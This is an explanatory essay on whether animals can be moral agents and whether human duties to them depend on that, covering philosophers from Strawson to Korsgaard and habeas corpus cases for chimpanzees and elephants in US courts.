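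People stop resenting a man who hurt them when they learn that he slipped, which excuses that one act. They also drop their resentment toward small children and people in a psychosis, whom they exempt altogether. They take what Strawson called the objective attitude toward those they exempt, managing, treating or training them instead of quarrelling with them. He thought parents constantly shift between this attitude and the ordinary one as a child grows up.

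Philosophers who followed Strawson mostly exempted animals from blame or ignored them. But good or ill will may not require reflection. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise anyway, because he responds to what makes the act right, which is that Jim is a person and his friend.

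Asia Ferrin (2019) applied this idea to animals. According to the summary in *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (Delon 2024), she argues that empathy is enough for an individual to respond to another's suffering, and so to act for a moral reason. Apes, whales and elephants have empathy to various degrees, so their acts can express good will. If this is right, the elephant Grace deserves credit for trying to lift the dying matriarch. Duane showed no concern for Lola's welfare, so he seems to have shown ill will, or at least indifference, and to be a fitting target of resentment.

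Arpaly does not go this far, because she doubts that a dog's mind can track things like friendship or respect for persons. Others think that blaming animals would be unfair. R. Jay Wallace argued in 1994 that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if they can understand moral reasons and govern their behaviour by them. Gary Watson treats resentment as a kind of demand, which makes sense only when its target can understand it. A field researcher who shouted at Duane would frighten him, but Duane would not understand that the shouting was about Lola.

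Ferrin accepts part of this. She thinks that some animals are responsible for what they do, but that humans are usually in no position to hold them responsible because they share too little language and social life. Members of the same species can hold each other responsible, and she suggests that some animals do resent and forgive each other. Bekoff and Pierce limit animals' moral agency to the animals' own communities. Rowlands objects that, on their view, nobody could praise the gorilla Binti Jua for helping a human child, and it would be hard to say why humans should not mistreat gorillas. Ferrin's version can avoid this objection because it limits who may blame an agent, not whom the agent can wrong.

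The evidence that animals hold each other responsible is thinner than Simoneau-Gilbert needs. She argues that their anger is a sign that they do. Animals form relationships and can recognise when another deliberately causes suffering, so they come to expect that their companions will not treat them this way, and their anger expresses that expectation. But Duane was angry because Lola did not do what he expected, and it would be strange to say that he resented a wrong. Anger looks more like resentment when it depends on the other's intentions, as when chimpanzees react less badly to poor food from a person who clearly cannot reach anything better. Even if chimpanzees resent their own mistreatment, Lola was dead and could not resent hers, and in Riedl's experiment chimpanzees did not punish a thief on the victim's behalf.

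### Apologies between dogs

In *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency* (2021), the philosopher Dorna Behdadi defines moral agents as those who take part in a practice of holding one another responsible, rather than those who have a particular mental capacity. This view goes back to Strawson. Participants learn norms, react when others break them, and respond intelligibly when others react to them. A participant can have an excuse for a particular act, but someone the others always exempt, such as a young child, is not yet a participant.

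Behdadi thinks that dogs and wolves qualify, mainly because of how they play. The central example is Bekoff's description of two dogs, Jethro and Zeke. When Jethro bit too hard, Zeke stopped playing. Jethro then bowed, as dogs do to invite play, and the game went on. Behdadi interprets Zeke's reaction as a request for an explanation and Jethro's bow as the reply. Behdadi compares this to a shove in a cafeteria queue. The person who was shoved says "ouch" and glares, and the other raises his open hands to show that he meant no harm, so they have exchanged a complaint and an excuse almost without words. Dogs also tend to forgive puppies for playing badly, much as people exempt children.

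Behdadi argues that dogs internalise the rules of play, rather than playing gently only because rough players get chased off, since play rarely turns into a fight even when one dog is much bigger and has little to fear. But a big dog that enjoys the game also has a reason to be gentle with a small one, because a hurt partner leaves. The bow is ambiguous too. Dogs bow more often when play is getting rougher, not only after one has been hurt, so a bow may just signal that the dog is still playing. An apology also admits wrongdoing, and nothing in the exchange shows that Jethro thought he had done something wrong.

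A better test would be whether dogs care why another individual let them down. Britta Schünemann and colleagues (2021) had a person pass treats to 51 dogs through a gap in a partition. The person sometimes withheld the treat on purpose, and sometimes dropped it or could not get it through. The dogs could walk round the partition and take the food, and they waited longer when the person had withheld it on purpose. They may have taken the withdrawn hand as a sign that the food was forbidden, which would not be resentment. Still, a dog that can tell unwillingness from clumsiness has part of what Strawson's attitudes require.

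Someone could accept all the facts about play and still deny that dogs are responsible, because taking part in such a practice may be a sign of responsibility in humans rather than what makes them responsible. Behdadi acknowledges this objection and replies, much as de Waal does, that humans often fail the traditional tests too. This is a good reason to doubt those tests, but it does not show that play is a good substitute.

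### A dilemma about moral subjects

If Ferrin is right, there is little room for moral subjects, Rowlands's category of beings that act for moral reasons but are not responsible. Delon turns this into a dilemma. On Rowlands's account, a chimpanzee that helps a companion because the companion is suffering can act for a moral reason. But on a quality-of-will theory, acting for that reason is enough to show good will, so the chimpanzee is also responsible. Rowlands could reply that responsibility requires something more, such as control or an understanding of right and wrong. He would then have to explain why responsibility requires these abilities but moral motives do not, or admit that he calls the motives "moral" only in a weak sense.

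Rowlands gives examples of people who seem to have morally bad motives without being responsible for them. One is the two boys who killed James Bulger. Another is Hitler in a world where determinism is true and nobody is responsible for anything, where Rowlands says Hitler's motives would still be morally abhorrent. Delon answers that people judge children's motives early partly because this is how children become responsible, a reason that does not apply to chimpanzees. Delon also argues that someone who thinks moral motives do not require control has little reason to think that blame requires it, and may as well say that Hitler is blameworthy.

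Delon acknowledges that the dilemma is only as strong as the theory of responsibility behind it. Anyone who agrees with Watson that blame is a demand can keep the category of moral subjects without much difficulty. Duane was cruel to Lola, but there is no point in demanding better of him because he could not understand the demand.

Delon ends up close to this view. He borrows Watson's distinction between attributing an act to someone's character and holding that person accountable for it. We can judge a dog brave or a chimpanzee brutal without expecting the animal to answer to us. Watson denies that animals are open even to judgements of character, but Delon thinks some may be. Delon and Rowlands would both call Duane's motives bad without holding him to account. They differ mainly over whether judging his character already counts as holding him responsible in some sense.

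In practice people move from one kind of judgement to the other, which is Delon's main worry. He cites a study in which Jared Piazza, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found that people grant less moral standing to animals they consider harmful, regardless of how intelligent or sentient they think the animals are. Some farmers are already hostile to wolves and coyotes, and a reputation for wickedness could make this worse.

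### Praise without blame

Praising animals seems less risky. Borchert and Rumana (2023), in *In praise of animals*, defend it on the grounds that an agent deserves praise for an act if the reasons why she did it are also the reasons that make it right. One of their examples is Scarlett, a stray cat who in 1996 carried her kittens one by one out of a burning building in Brooklyn and suffered severe burns. If she went back because the kittens were in danger, and that danger made it right to go back, then she deserves praise. Borchert and Rumana argue that it is untenable to admire Huck Finn but balk at admiring a cat. They concede that they have little to say to a Kantian who does not admire Huck.

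They also distinguish between deserving praise and being someone others should praise. The American Legion's medal meant nothing to the gorilla Binti Jua. Her indifference is a reason not to give gorillas medals, but it does not affect whether her act was admirable. Many people who find it silly to praise a cat may be thinking only of the act of praising it, not of whether it deserves praise.

Scarlett may have acted on instinct, but a human mother's urge to save her children is also very old, and nobody withholds praise from her for that reason. This is a better reply than Borchert and Rumana's. They call instinct an empty explanation, because an instinct in the strict sense is a stereotyped, inherited pattern of movement, and Scarlett faced a situation that was new to her. That seems only half right, because although the fire was new, mother cats routinely carry kittens by the scruff to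 safer places.

Praise may also be easier to deserve than blame. Some philosophers think it is fair to blame someone only if she could have acted otherwise, but that a person who saves a child deserves praise even if she could not have brought herself to abandon it. Borchert and Rumana suggest that predators often have no acceptable alternative to killing. This excuses a lion much more than it excuses Duane, who could have given up and gone to look for food. So the asymmetry does not justify praising the kind animals and excusing all the rest, and people do not always want to excuse them. Borchert and Rumana mention a popular online forum for videos of animals being "jerks", and think its users' attitude is often correct.

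### Whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer

People can blame Duane without doing anything to him. Eli Shupe (2021), in *Punishing Moral Animals*, considers what follows for punishment. The argument assumes retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to the wrong they did, whether or not their suffering does any good. It can be set out like this:

1. Some animals are moral agents.
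2. Some of these animals do wrong and have no excuse.
3. Moral agents who do wrong and have no excuse deserve punishment.
4. So some animals deserve punishment.

Shupe then asks who is best placed to punish them, and explores the answer that humans are.

Korsgaard and Rowlands would deny that any animal is a moral agent in the relevant sense. But if they exclude Duane by a demanding standard, they may also have to excuse people whom nearly everyone blames, such as a man in a rage. Those who think that agency comes in degrees can reply more mildly that if Duane is an agent only to a small degree, he deserves only a small punishment, and he may have suffered worse in an ordinary fight.

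Another way out is to reject retributivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Shupe, suggests that if punishing animals is absurd, the fault may lie with retributivism and not with the idea that animals are agents. On other theories, punishment has to protect people, deter crime or reform the offender. Other chimpanzees would learn little from what humans did to Duane, and keepers who separated a captive Duane from the females would be protecting the females, not punishing him. A retributivist could instead hold that wrongdoers deserve punishment only if they can understand what it is for. This condition is plausible for humans too. Many people would see little justice in punishing a man whose dementia had left him unable to remember his crime or understand why he was in prison.

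Finally, one can grant that Duane deserves punishment but deny that humans have standing to impose it. Believing that a foreign government mistreats its citizens does not give people the right to jail its ministers. Humans also set the snares that injure chimpanzees at Budongo, which makes them unconvincing as impartial judges. But other chimpanzees seem unlikely to punish Duane for Lola's sake, so on this view he would deserve a punishment that nobody may give him. This position is coherent but odd, and amending the premise about desert seems a better way to block the conclusion.

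Some philosophers prefer to adapt punishment to the animal. In *Animal Punishment and the Conditions of Responsibility*, Garthoff (2019) sorts animals by their mental capacities and asks which forms of punishment, if any, suit each category. He thinks people over-intellectualise punishment when they take humans as their only model. His approach is most relevant to the animals that humans already scold.

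### Scolding a dog

Many owners take a dog's "guilty look" (lowered ears, crouching, looking away) as a sign that it knows it has done wrong. Alexandra Horowitz (2009) tested this with 14 pet dogs. Each owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room. Horowitz then either gave the dog the treat or took it away, and she did not always tell the owner the truth about which she had done. Owners scolded the dogs they believed had disobeyed. The dogs showed more of the guilty look when scolded, whether or not they had eaten the treat, and the effect was strongest in dogs that had obeyed.

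In a later experiment, Ljerka Ostojić and colleagues (2015) asked owners to judge from their dog's greeting whether it had eaten forbidden food while they were out. The owners did no better than chance. So the guilty look is probably a response to an angry person, or to signs that a person is about to be angry. Dogs may still feel guilt without showing it. But the findings weaken Behdadi's suggestion that a dog may be showing remorse when it crouches and averts its eyes after another dog rebukes it, because the guilty look involves much the same movements.

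The experiments also help distinguish training from blame. Training aims to change what a dog will do, so a correction should come within moments of the act, or the dog will connect it with something else. Blame expresses a judgement of what the dog has already done. Shouting at a dog for a shoe it chewed three hours earlier achieves little as training or as blame. The dog may learn only that it gets shouted at when its owner comes home to a chewed shoe. Scolding a small child who does not fully understand makes more sense, because it helps teach her to understand.

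In *Justice for Animals* (2022), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that trained dogs can reliably follow rules, so we should hold them accountable to some extent, for instance for biting a child. Simoneau-Gilbert also thinks we may be justified in holding some domesticated animals responsible. Many owners already respond this way, since they are more disappointed when a well-trained dog snaps at a guest than when a frightened stray does.

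It is less clear that dogs follow rules because they accept them. Josep Call and colleagues (2003) forbade dogs to take a piece of food and found that they took it more often when the experimenter had turned away or closed her eyes. This suggests the dogs knew who would enforce the rule. Many people also speed when they see no police, but most can say why there is a speed limit. Nussbaum's view is most plausible if accountability means expecting more of a trained dog and trusting it less after it bites, and least plausible if it means the dog deserves to suffer.

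Behdadi has since argued that a household can be a shared practice of responsibility, in which dogs and people make claims on each other. Because people have nearly all the power and understand far more, animals will more often be the ones with a complaint. When a dog bites a child, much of the blame usually belongs to a person, such as an owner who never trained the dog or who left it alone with a toddler.

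## Whether human duties to animals depend on animals being moral agents

Most people assume that an owner who excuses her dog for biting a child still has to feed it. But many philosophers have held that a being with no duties has no claims on anyone, or only weak ones. On their view, what people may do to a pig depends heavily on whether pigs are moral agents. If they are mistaken, people might owe as much to a pig that has never helped anyone as to Binti Jua, a gorilla who helped an injured boy.

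Much of the dispute is about direct duties, which people owe to the animal itself. Indirect duties concern the animal, but people owe them to other humans or to themselves, just as people have a duty to a car's owner not to scratch the car.

### Kant and the old dog

Kant thought that every duty concerning animals was indirect. He classed animals as things because they are not rational, and wrote that people may deal with them as they please. Yet he criticised a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. In lectures from the 1780s, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*, he explained that the man breaks no duty to the dog, "for the dog cannot judge", but damages the humanity he ought to show to people. Kant's reason was that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard toward humans too. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he made avoiding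 such cruelty a duty people have to themselves. He accepted quick and painless slaughter but condemned agonising experiments done only out of curiosity. He also thought people should be grateful to an old horse or dog, as if it belonged to the household.

Kant's advice to be kind to animals is humane, but his reason, that cruelty to them makes people cruel to each other, is weak. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 why killing animals should make people more violent toward each other if there is nothing wrong with it in itself. Hitting a baseball does not make people more likely to hit someone's head. Cruelty to a dog may well harden a man, but probably because he has to ignore the dog's pain, which matters, to carry on. If a man burned a cat and then treated people exactly as before, Kant's argument would give no reason to object.

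The Encyclopedia adds that the theory would treat non-rational humans the same way. Whipping a child with severe brain damage would be wrong only because of how it affected the person doing the whipping or other people.

### Rights as claims between agents

In *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research* (Cohen 1986), an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, the American philosopher Carl Cohen argued that animals have no rights at all:

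1. A right is a claim, or potential claim, that one party can exercise against another.
2. Such claims make sense only among beings who can understand rules of duty that bind everyone, themselves included.
3. No animal can understand such rules, so no animal has rights, and an experiment cannot violate them.

Cohen still thought that people have obligations to animals, because many obligations do not correspond to anyone's right. He thought he ought to exercise his dog and take her to the vet though she had no right to either, just as he might be obliged to pay his son's college fees though his son had no right to the money. These look like direct duties, so even Cohen did not think that all direct duties depend on moral agency. But on his account, a large benefit to others can override the protection animals have. A researcher needs consent to experiment on a human, however valuable the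 experiment, but not to experiment on a dog. Cohen concluded that medical research should use more animals to spare human volunteers from risk.

Better evidence of sympathy in chimpanzees would not have changed his mind. He granted that animals care passionately for their young, but he required something more like Korsgaard's reflection. An animal would have to be able to apply a moral rule to a case and see that it ought not to do something.

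Cohen's argument depends on its second step. According to *Animal Rights*, a chapter in a Palgrave handbook, philosophers base rights either on the will, roughly a person's control over what others may do, or on interests. A will theorist can agree with Cohen about animals, but has trouble explaining how babies have rights, since they can neither make a claim nor waive one. On the interest theory, a being has a right when its interest is important enough to put others under a duty, and somebody else can make the claim for it, as a guardian does for a child. Cohen assumed something close to the will theory without arguing for it.

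The philosopher Tibor Machan defended a similar conclusion in *Putting Humans First* (2004) by ranking species. He thought that people have moral tasks, since each person can succeed or fail at living well, and that this makes them more important than other animals. In his view, rights protect each person's freedom to carry out these tasks. He held that a pig has no such tasks and does not need this freedom, so people may use pigs for good purposes, though not with wanton cruelty.

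This is a plausible account of some rights, such as freedom of conscience, which would be no use to a pig. But the right not to be burned mainly protects people from pain, and someone who has neglected every moral task in his life still has it. Being more important also doesn't usually entitle anyone to use others. Drivers should make way for a surgeon hurrying to an emergency, but she may not take a driver's kidney for her patient.

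### Contracts that leave animals out

Other philosophers explain justice or morality as an agreement, which seems to exclude anyone who cannot make agreements. The most influential modern version is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, class or talents, so nobody can tailor the rules to suit themselves. They are moral persons, meaning they have a sense of justice and a conception of what is good for them.

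Rawls thought that people do not seem to owe strict justice to creatures without a sense of justice, though he did not claim that having one is necessary for being owed justice. He thought cruelty to animals was wrong and that their capacity for pleasure and pain gives people duties of compassion, but he left these duties outside his theory of justice. He also held that, above a minimum, a greater sense of justice does not entitle anyone to more justice, just as a point near the edge of a circle is as much inside it as the centre is.

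Peter Carruthers went further in *The Animals Issue* (1992). He argued that all of morality consists of the rules that rational agents would agree on for living together. Animals take no part in the agreement, so people have no direct duties to them. To explain why cruelty to animals is still bad, he imagined Astrid, who leaves Earth forever in a rocket with a cat and uses it as a dartboard out of boredom. No other human will ever suffer for what she does, but Carruthers thought that her act reveals a cruel character, which people have reason to object to because it normally affects how someone treats humans. Nozick's question applies here too, because if the cat's pain gives Astrid no reason to stop, it is hard to see what makes her cruel rather than merely odd.

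In the late 1990s, Rowlands used Rawls's veil of ignorance to defend animals' rights. The veil hides people's talents and class from them when they choose the rules, because nobody deserves to be born with these and so nobody should profit from them. Rowlands argued that the veil should also hide whether they are rational or human, since nobody does anything to deserve being born that way either. Someone who might turn out to be a pig on a factory farm would be reckless to agree to factory farming.

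One objection is that a pig could not help choose the rules. Rowlands can reply that choosing rules requires reason but living under them does not. For example, a person who writes instructions for her own care in case she develops dementia needs her reason only while writing them. Another objection is that Rowlands may not have been able to be a pig. He may not have been able to have different parents either, yet he can still ask what rules would be fair to those parents' children.

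A more serious difficulty is that Rowlands's contract is a good way to work out what people owe animals, but a weaker proof that they owe them anything. If the agreement creates morality, as in the tradition that goes back to Thomas Hobbes, then nothing is unfair before people agree, and nobody has a reason to extend the veil to animals. Rowlands instead follows Kant's tradition and treats the contract as a method for working out what fairness already requires. But people have to decide whom they owe fairness before they can use the method, so anyone who puts pigs behind the veil has already decided that pigs count. Likewise, anyone who leaves animals out has already decided that they don't count, so a contract without them is weak proof that people owe them nothing.

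### Grounds that do not require agency

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer took up Jeremy Bentham's question from the 1780s about animals, "Can they suffer?" He argued that pain is bad for whoever feels it, so similar pains deserve equal weight whatever the species. Toothache hurts a shoplifter as much as a professor of ethics, and no dentist would withhold anaesthetic because a patient had never thought about duty. Equal weight can still call for different treatment, because a slap that a horse barely notices would badly hurt a baby, and a pig would gain nothing from the right to vote.

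Singer popularised the term "speciesism" for giving the same interest less weight because it belongs to another species, and he compared it with racism. Cohen called the comparison atrocious and described himself as a speciesist, arguing that races do not differ in any way that matters morally, whereas species differ enormously. Species do differ enormously, but Singer can accept this because his argument requires only that the ability to reason about morality does not change how much a burn matters. Cohen does not address that claim by listing differences between species.

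Cohen also argued that even if human and animal pain counted equally, the benefits of curing diseases through animal research outweigh the suffering it has caused. Singer responded by asking whether a researcher would perform the same experiment on an orphaned human with severe brain damage and no greater awareness than the animal. If not, he argued, the researcher is not really weighing suffering against benefits.

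Tom Regan distrusted adding up gains and losses across individuals because this allows people to sacrifice one whenever others gain enough. He based rights on being a "subject of a life", which means having beliefs, desires, memories, emotions, some sense of the future, and a life that can go well or badly for oneself. Regan thought that all such individuals have equal value, so nobody may treat them merely as resources. He argued for this partly by asking what is wrong with harming moral agents. Hitting an adult human hurts him and frustrates his desires, and hitting a dog does the same to the dog. Anyone who says that only the human is wronged would have to explain why the ability to judge right and wrong makes the difference.

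Regan was confident that normal mammals aged one year or more are subjects of a life. Newborn babies may not be, since they probably have little sense of the future. He treated being a subject of a life as sufficient but not necessary for having rights, so his criterion neither excludes newborns nor explains their rights. Singer's criterion, the capacity to suffer, covers them more easily.

Korsgaard denies that animals are moral agents but still holds that people have direct duties to them. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she argues that Kant failed to distinguish the ability to make moral laws from the protection those laws provide. Only rational beings can make the laws, but the laws can also protect others, just as a parliament of adults can pass laws for the sake of children.

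Korsgaard extends the protection to animals because of how people treat their own good. A woman with an abscess wants it treated, and she expects others to accept her pain as a reason to help. She expects this because the pain is bad for her, not because she can reason about duty. Korsgaard wrote in 2007, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that many of the concerns people ask each other to respect "spring from our animal nature, not from our rational nature". So in asking others to respect her good, the woman is committed to the view that what is good or bad for a creature matters, and things can be good or bad for a pig too.

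A traditional Kantian might object that others should relieve the woman's pain only because she, a rational being, has decided to get rid of it. This seems wrong in the case of babies, because a dentist should numb a baby's gum even though the baby has decided nothing. An egoist is harder to answer. He can say that he looks after his own good because it is his, and that this doesn't commit him to caring about anyone else's. But this would be as much a problem for duties to humans as for duties to pigs.

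Korsgaard also replies to Machan that things are always important *to* someone. A woman's life matters most to her and a pig's to the pig, and there is no further point of view from which the woman's life could simply be more important. This is more than most people will accept, but Korsgaard's case for direct duties does not depend on it.

### An infant and a pig

Singer's question about the orphan is a version of the species-overlap argument. People often call it the argument from marginal cases, but that name suggests that some humans are only marginally human. A three-month-old girl and an adult pig can illustrate how it works:

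1. Only moral agents have a direct claim to moral concern.
2. The infant is not a moral agent.
3. So the infant has no direct claim, and a man who burns her wrongs at most her parents, himself or society.
4. But he plainly wrongs her.
5. So it is false that only moral agents have a direct claim.

Nothing in these steps depends on what pigs are like. The pig comes in when we ask what the infant's claim rests on:

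6. The infant's claim rests on such things as her ability to feel pain and fear and to want comfort.
7. The pig has these abilities at least to the same degree, and is better at learning and remembering.
8. So the pig has a similar claim, unless there is some other morally important difference between the two.

The first half of the argument is very strong, because rejecting it requires denying that the man wrongs the infant. A few philosophers have come close to denying this. R. G. Frey, who defended animal research, accepted that some humans have less valuable lives than some animals, and he could not rule out experiments on such humans. Most people would rather give up the claim that only agents count morally.

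The second half is weaker, because so much depends on the words "unless there is some other morally important difference". It also covers only claims such as not being hurt, so the infant might still have claims that a pig lacks, for instance to an education.

Some philosophers who care about animals dislike the argument for another reason. *Animal Rights* reports Eva Kittay and Alice Crary's complaint that the argument describes people with severe cognitive disabilities in reductive terms. It also reports the worry that audiences may respond by treating those people worse instead of treating animals better. These are reasons to make the argument carefully, but not to think that it fails. Using an infant as the example is less offensive, but it invites the reply that the infant will grow up.

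### Four differences between them

Cohen thought that the capacity for moral judgement belongs to humans as a kind and is not a test to apply to them one by one. "What humans retain when disabled, animals have never had," he wrote. But it is unclear what a child born with a severe cognitive disability retains, since she has never had the capacity either.

The kind view also lets someone's treatment depend on what is normal for others. James Rachels imagined a chimpanzee that had learned to read and speak English and wanted to attend university. It would be absurd to turn him away because other chimpanzees cannot read. Every individual also belongs to many kinds. The infant is a human, a primate and a creature that can suffer. Nathan Nobis pointed out in 2004 that some creatures that can suffer are moral agents, so if a whole kind has rights because some of its members are moral agents, the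 pig has rights too.

A better version of the argument appeals to misfortune. A man who can never make a moral choice has missed part of a full human life, while a pig that can't make one has missed nothing. This explains why people owe the man therapy and support that would be pointless for a pig, but not why the pig's pain would matter less than his.

One proposed difference between an infant and a pig is that the infant will probably become a moral agent and the pig will not. Rawls appealed to potential when he held that people owe justice to anyone with the capacity for a sense of justice, whether or not it has developed yet. He admitted that people who have permanently lost it might be a difficulty. Joel Feinberg observed that Jimmy Carter was a potential president at the age of six, which gave him no authority over the army. Potential may explain why adults should teach an infant to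 read and share, but it does not explain why burning her is wrong, since that would be just as wrong if she had a fatal illness and could not live to her first birthday.

Some philosophers therefore widen the condition. Shelly Kagan appeals to the fact that some people without advanced abilities could have had them, which would cover the dying infant. But it is odd that what might have happened to her should determine how much her pain matters now. Allen Wood, a Kantian, suggests that a being has a direct claim if it will have a rational nature, once had one, or has part of one or the conditions it depends on. This covers every human in the examples so far. But reasoning depends partly on desires, feelings and attention, so Wood's condition covers the pig as well.

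The infant has a family and a community who care about her, and such ties do create duties. A father may save his own child from a fire before a stranger's. But these ties do not usually permit him to harm people outside them, and he may not use the stranger's child in an experiment. If the infant's claim came entirely from being loved, an abandoned infant would have no claim, and a family's pet pig would have a stronger claim than the abandoned infant. So relationships seem to add duties to a basic claim that does not depend on them.

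Carruthers could not say that infants take part in the agreement, so he argued that the agents who do would have reasons to protect them. He held that there is no sharp line between an infant and a child who can reason, or between a slow adult and one with a severe disability. Any rule that tried to draw one would invite abuse, whereas the line between humans and animals is clear. He also argued that people love their babies and ageing parents too deeply to live peacefully under rules that left those relatives unprotected. He concluded that rational agents who wanted a stable society would give every human full moral standing.

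Carruthers's solution is clever because it does not rely on any hidden difference between the infant and the pig. But societies in which parents abandoned unwanted babies have lasted for centuries. Carruthers can reply that such societies relied on poverty, tradition or false beliefs, and that free and equal agents would never have agreed to their rules. Even so, his theory gives the wrong reason for protecting the infant. Burning her is wrong because of what it does to her, and would still be wrong if her relatives were indifferent and society were calm. His theory would also have to protect animals if enough people came to love them as deeply as they love infants, which many pet owners say they already do.

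None of the four differences explains why the infant's pain gives her a direct claim and the pig's does not. Some may explain why people owe humans more in other ways, so a person can accept the argument and still save the infant before the pig from a burning barn.

### Tommy and his legal duties

The same dispute has reached American courts through habeas corpus, a legal procedure that makes anyone holding a prisoner justify the detention to a judge. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a nonprofit founded by the lawyer Steven Wise, has brought such cases for chimpanzees and elephants since 2013. It argues that intelligent, autonomous animals have a right to liberty and asks courts to move them to sanctuaries, usually without claiming that their owners are breaking any law.

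On 4 December 2014, five New York appeal judges unanimously refused to apply habeas corpus to Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owners kept him in Gloversville. Peters (2014), in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, wrote that society gives its members rights in exchange for accepting responsibilities. Because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or answer for what they do, she found it inappropriate to give them a right to liberty. She took this reasoning from social contract theory and quoted the law professor Richard Cupp's view that rights are connected to moral agency.

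Peters anticipated the overlap problem. In a footnote she conceded that some humans are less able than others to bear duties, but added that humans can bear them "collectively". This is Cohen's appeal to kind, and it has the same weakness, since an infant cannot bear a duty either collectively or on her own. Tommy's case also shows how different legal duties are from moral agency. A corporation has legal duties because people act on its behalf, although nobody thinks it has a conscience.

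In *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*, Wise called the grounds of the ruling unprecedented. In 2018 a group of philosophers that included Kristin Andrews, Gary Comstock and Jeff Sebo submitted a brief to New York's highest court on behalf of Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko. They examined four ways of deciding who is a person. They argued that species membership is arbitrary by itself, and that a social contract can make people citizens but not persons, because they must already be persons to agree to it. If personhood depends on belonging to a community, they argued, chimpanzees that have lived among humans for decades qualify. They also argued that chimpanzees qualify if personhood depends on abilities such as autonomy.

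The reply about contracts is the best of these because it addresses the reason Peters gave. The point about community is less convincing, because by that standard a chimpanzee would lose its claim if it lived in the forest.

The court declined to hear the case. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed on procedural grounds but wrote separately that infants and comatose adults cannot bear duties either, and that nobody would object to a petition on their behalf.

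### Happy the elephant

Four years later the same court did hear a case, about an Asian elephant named Happy who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for more than 40 years. Korsgaard was among the philosophers who filed briefs. On 14 June 2022 the judges ruled against Happy, five to two. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, DiFiore (2022) wrote for the majority that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans", whatever their intelligence. She also argued that personhood often goes with the ability to bear duties, which animals lack both individually and collectively, and that a ruling for Happy would threaten farming, medical research and the ownership of pets.

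Judge Rowan Wilson replied in dissent that the majority had confused "who can confer rights with who can hold rights". He argued that humans can give rights to elephants even though elephants cannot give rights to anyone, just as humans give rights to children and to profoundly disabled adults who will never take on a duty. He rejected the answer that such people have rights because they belong to the human species, since social contract theory does not let some members of a species agree to the contract on behalf of others.

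Wilson also argued that animals already hold legal rights, because wherever the law imposes a duty, someone has a right to its performance. He cited, among other examples, the federal law that protects eagles. This example is weak because Congress may have wanted to protect eagles for the sake of the American public, in which case the duty would be indirect, of the sort Kant described. Laws against torturing dogs are a better example, since they are hard to explain except as protecting the dog.

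Wilson's history of habeas corpus is more persuasive against the majority's claim that the writ does not apply to those without legal standing. English and American judges had used it to free enslaved people whom the law classed as property. DiFiore called the comparison with enslaved people odious. Wilson and Judge Jenny Rivera, the other dissenter, answered that they were describing the writ's history, not equating anyone with an elephant.

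Wilson opened with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man from the Congo whom the same zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906. The New York Times reported at the time that scientists did not rate his people highly "in the human scale". The majority could have used this example too, since the way people degraded Benga by ranking his abilities is a good reason not to make human liberty depend on abilities at all. But protecting every human regardless of ability is compatible with protecting some animals because of what captivity does to them.

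Rivera thought the majority's main reason was circular, because it amounted to saying that humans have the right because they are human. It is circular as a moral argument. DiFiore raised a stronger objection by asking where the dissenters would stop. They would have helped elephants but said little that would exclude pigs or chickens, which often live in much smaller enclosures. The overlap argument gives no reason to stop at elephants. Singer sees that as a merit, but a judge who has to rule on one zoo may well find it alarming.

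### Rulings since Happy

Some later courts have avoided the question of duties. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court ruled 6–0 against five elderly African elephants. The state's habeas corpus law applies to any "person", which the judges took to mean a human being. They added that the protection depends on being a person, not on being autonomous, so the elephants' intelligence made no difference. A group of philosophers, again including Comstock and Sebo, had filed a brief in the case.

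This reasoning covers infants, because they are persons in the ordinary sense, but it gives no moral reason for treating the elephant differently. Judges interpreting a statute do not need a moral reason, and the Colorado judges left any change in the law to the legislature.

On 5 October, Kunselman (2026) took the same approach more bluntly in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*: "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ." The ruling covers five elephants in Pennsylvania and does not set a precedent.

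In October 2025 a Michigan appeal court returned to the social contract when it rejected a petition for seven chimpanzees at a zoo in the Upper Peninsula. Drawing on Hobbes and the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, it reasoned that chimpanzees cannot give up part of their liberty in exchange for the protection of the law. According to Daily Press' *Court* (2025), the judges also wrote that an exception for intelligent animals "has no natural stopping point".

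In July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court declined to review the appeal court's decision in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*. Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented, drawing on a brief by Comstock, Singer and Adam Lerner. They argued that no classical contract theorist had based basic rights on the ability to bear duties. John Locke thought people had rights before any government existed, and that governments exist to protect them. Hobbes's theory gives the appeal court more support, but they noted that he saw his reasoning would deny legal rights to many humans as well as to animals. Welch concluded that the appeal court's reasoning must fail, since otherwise people too young or too ill to make decisions could not seek habeas corpus.

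According to the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026), an appeal court in Hawaii relied on the Michigan ruling in January 2026 when it held that two Asian elephants at the Honolulu Zoo are not persons. Fahey, now retired from the New York court, filed a brief supporting the elephants in October, and the Hawaii Supreme Court heard the case on 9 November. Angarone (2026), in *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*, reports that the elephants, Mari and Vaigai, are 51 and 41 and share a 1.5-acre enclosure. The court had not ruled by early December. A victory would not free the elephants immediately, because their lawyers have asked only for a hearing on whether the zoo may keep them.

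## What humans would owe animals that have moral capacities

A pig that can feel pain has a claim not to be burned, whether or not she cares about other pigs. If some pigs care about others, people may owe them more, because those pigs can lose things that a pig who cares only about herself cannot.

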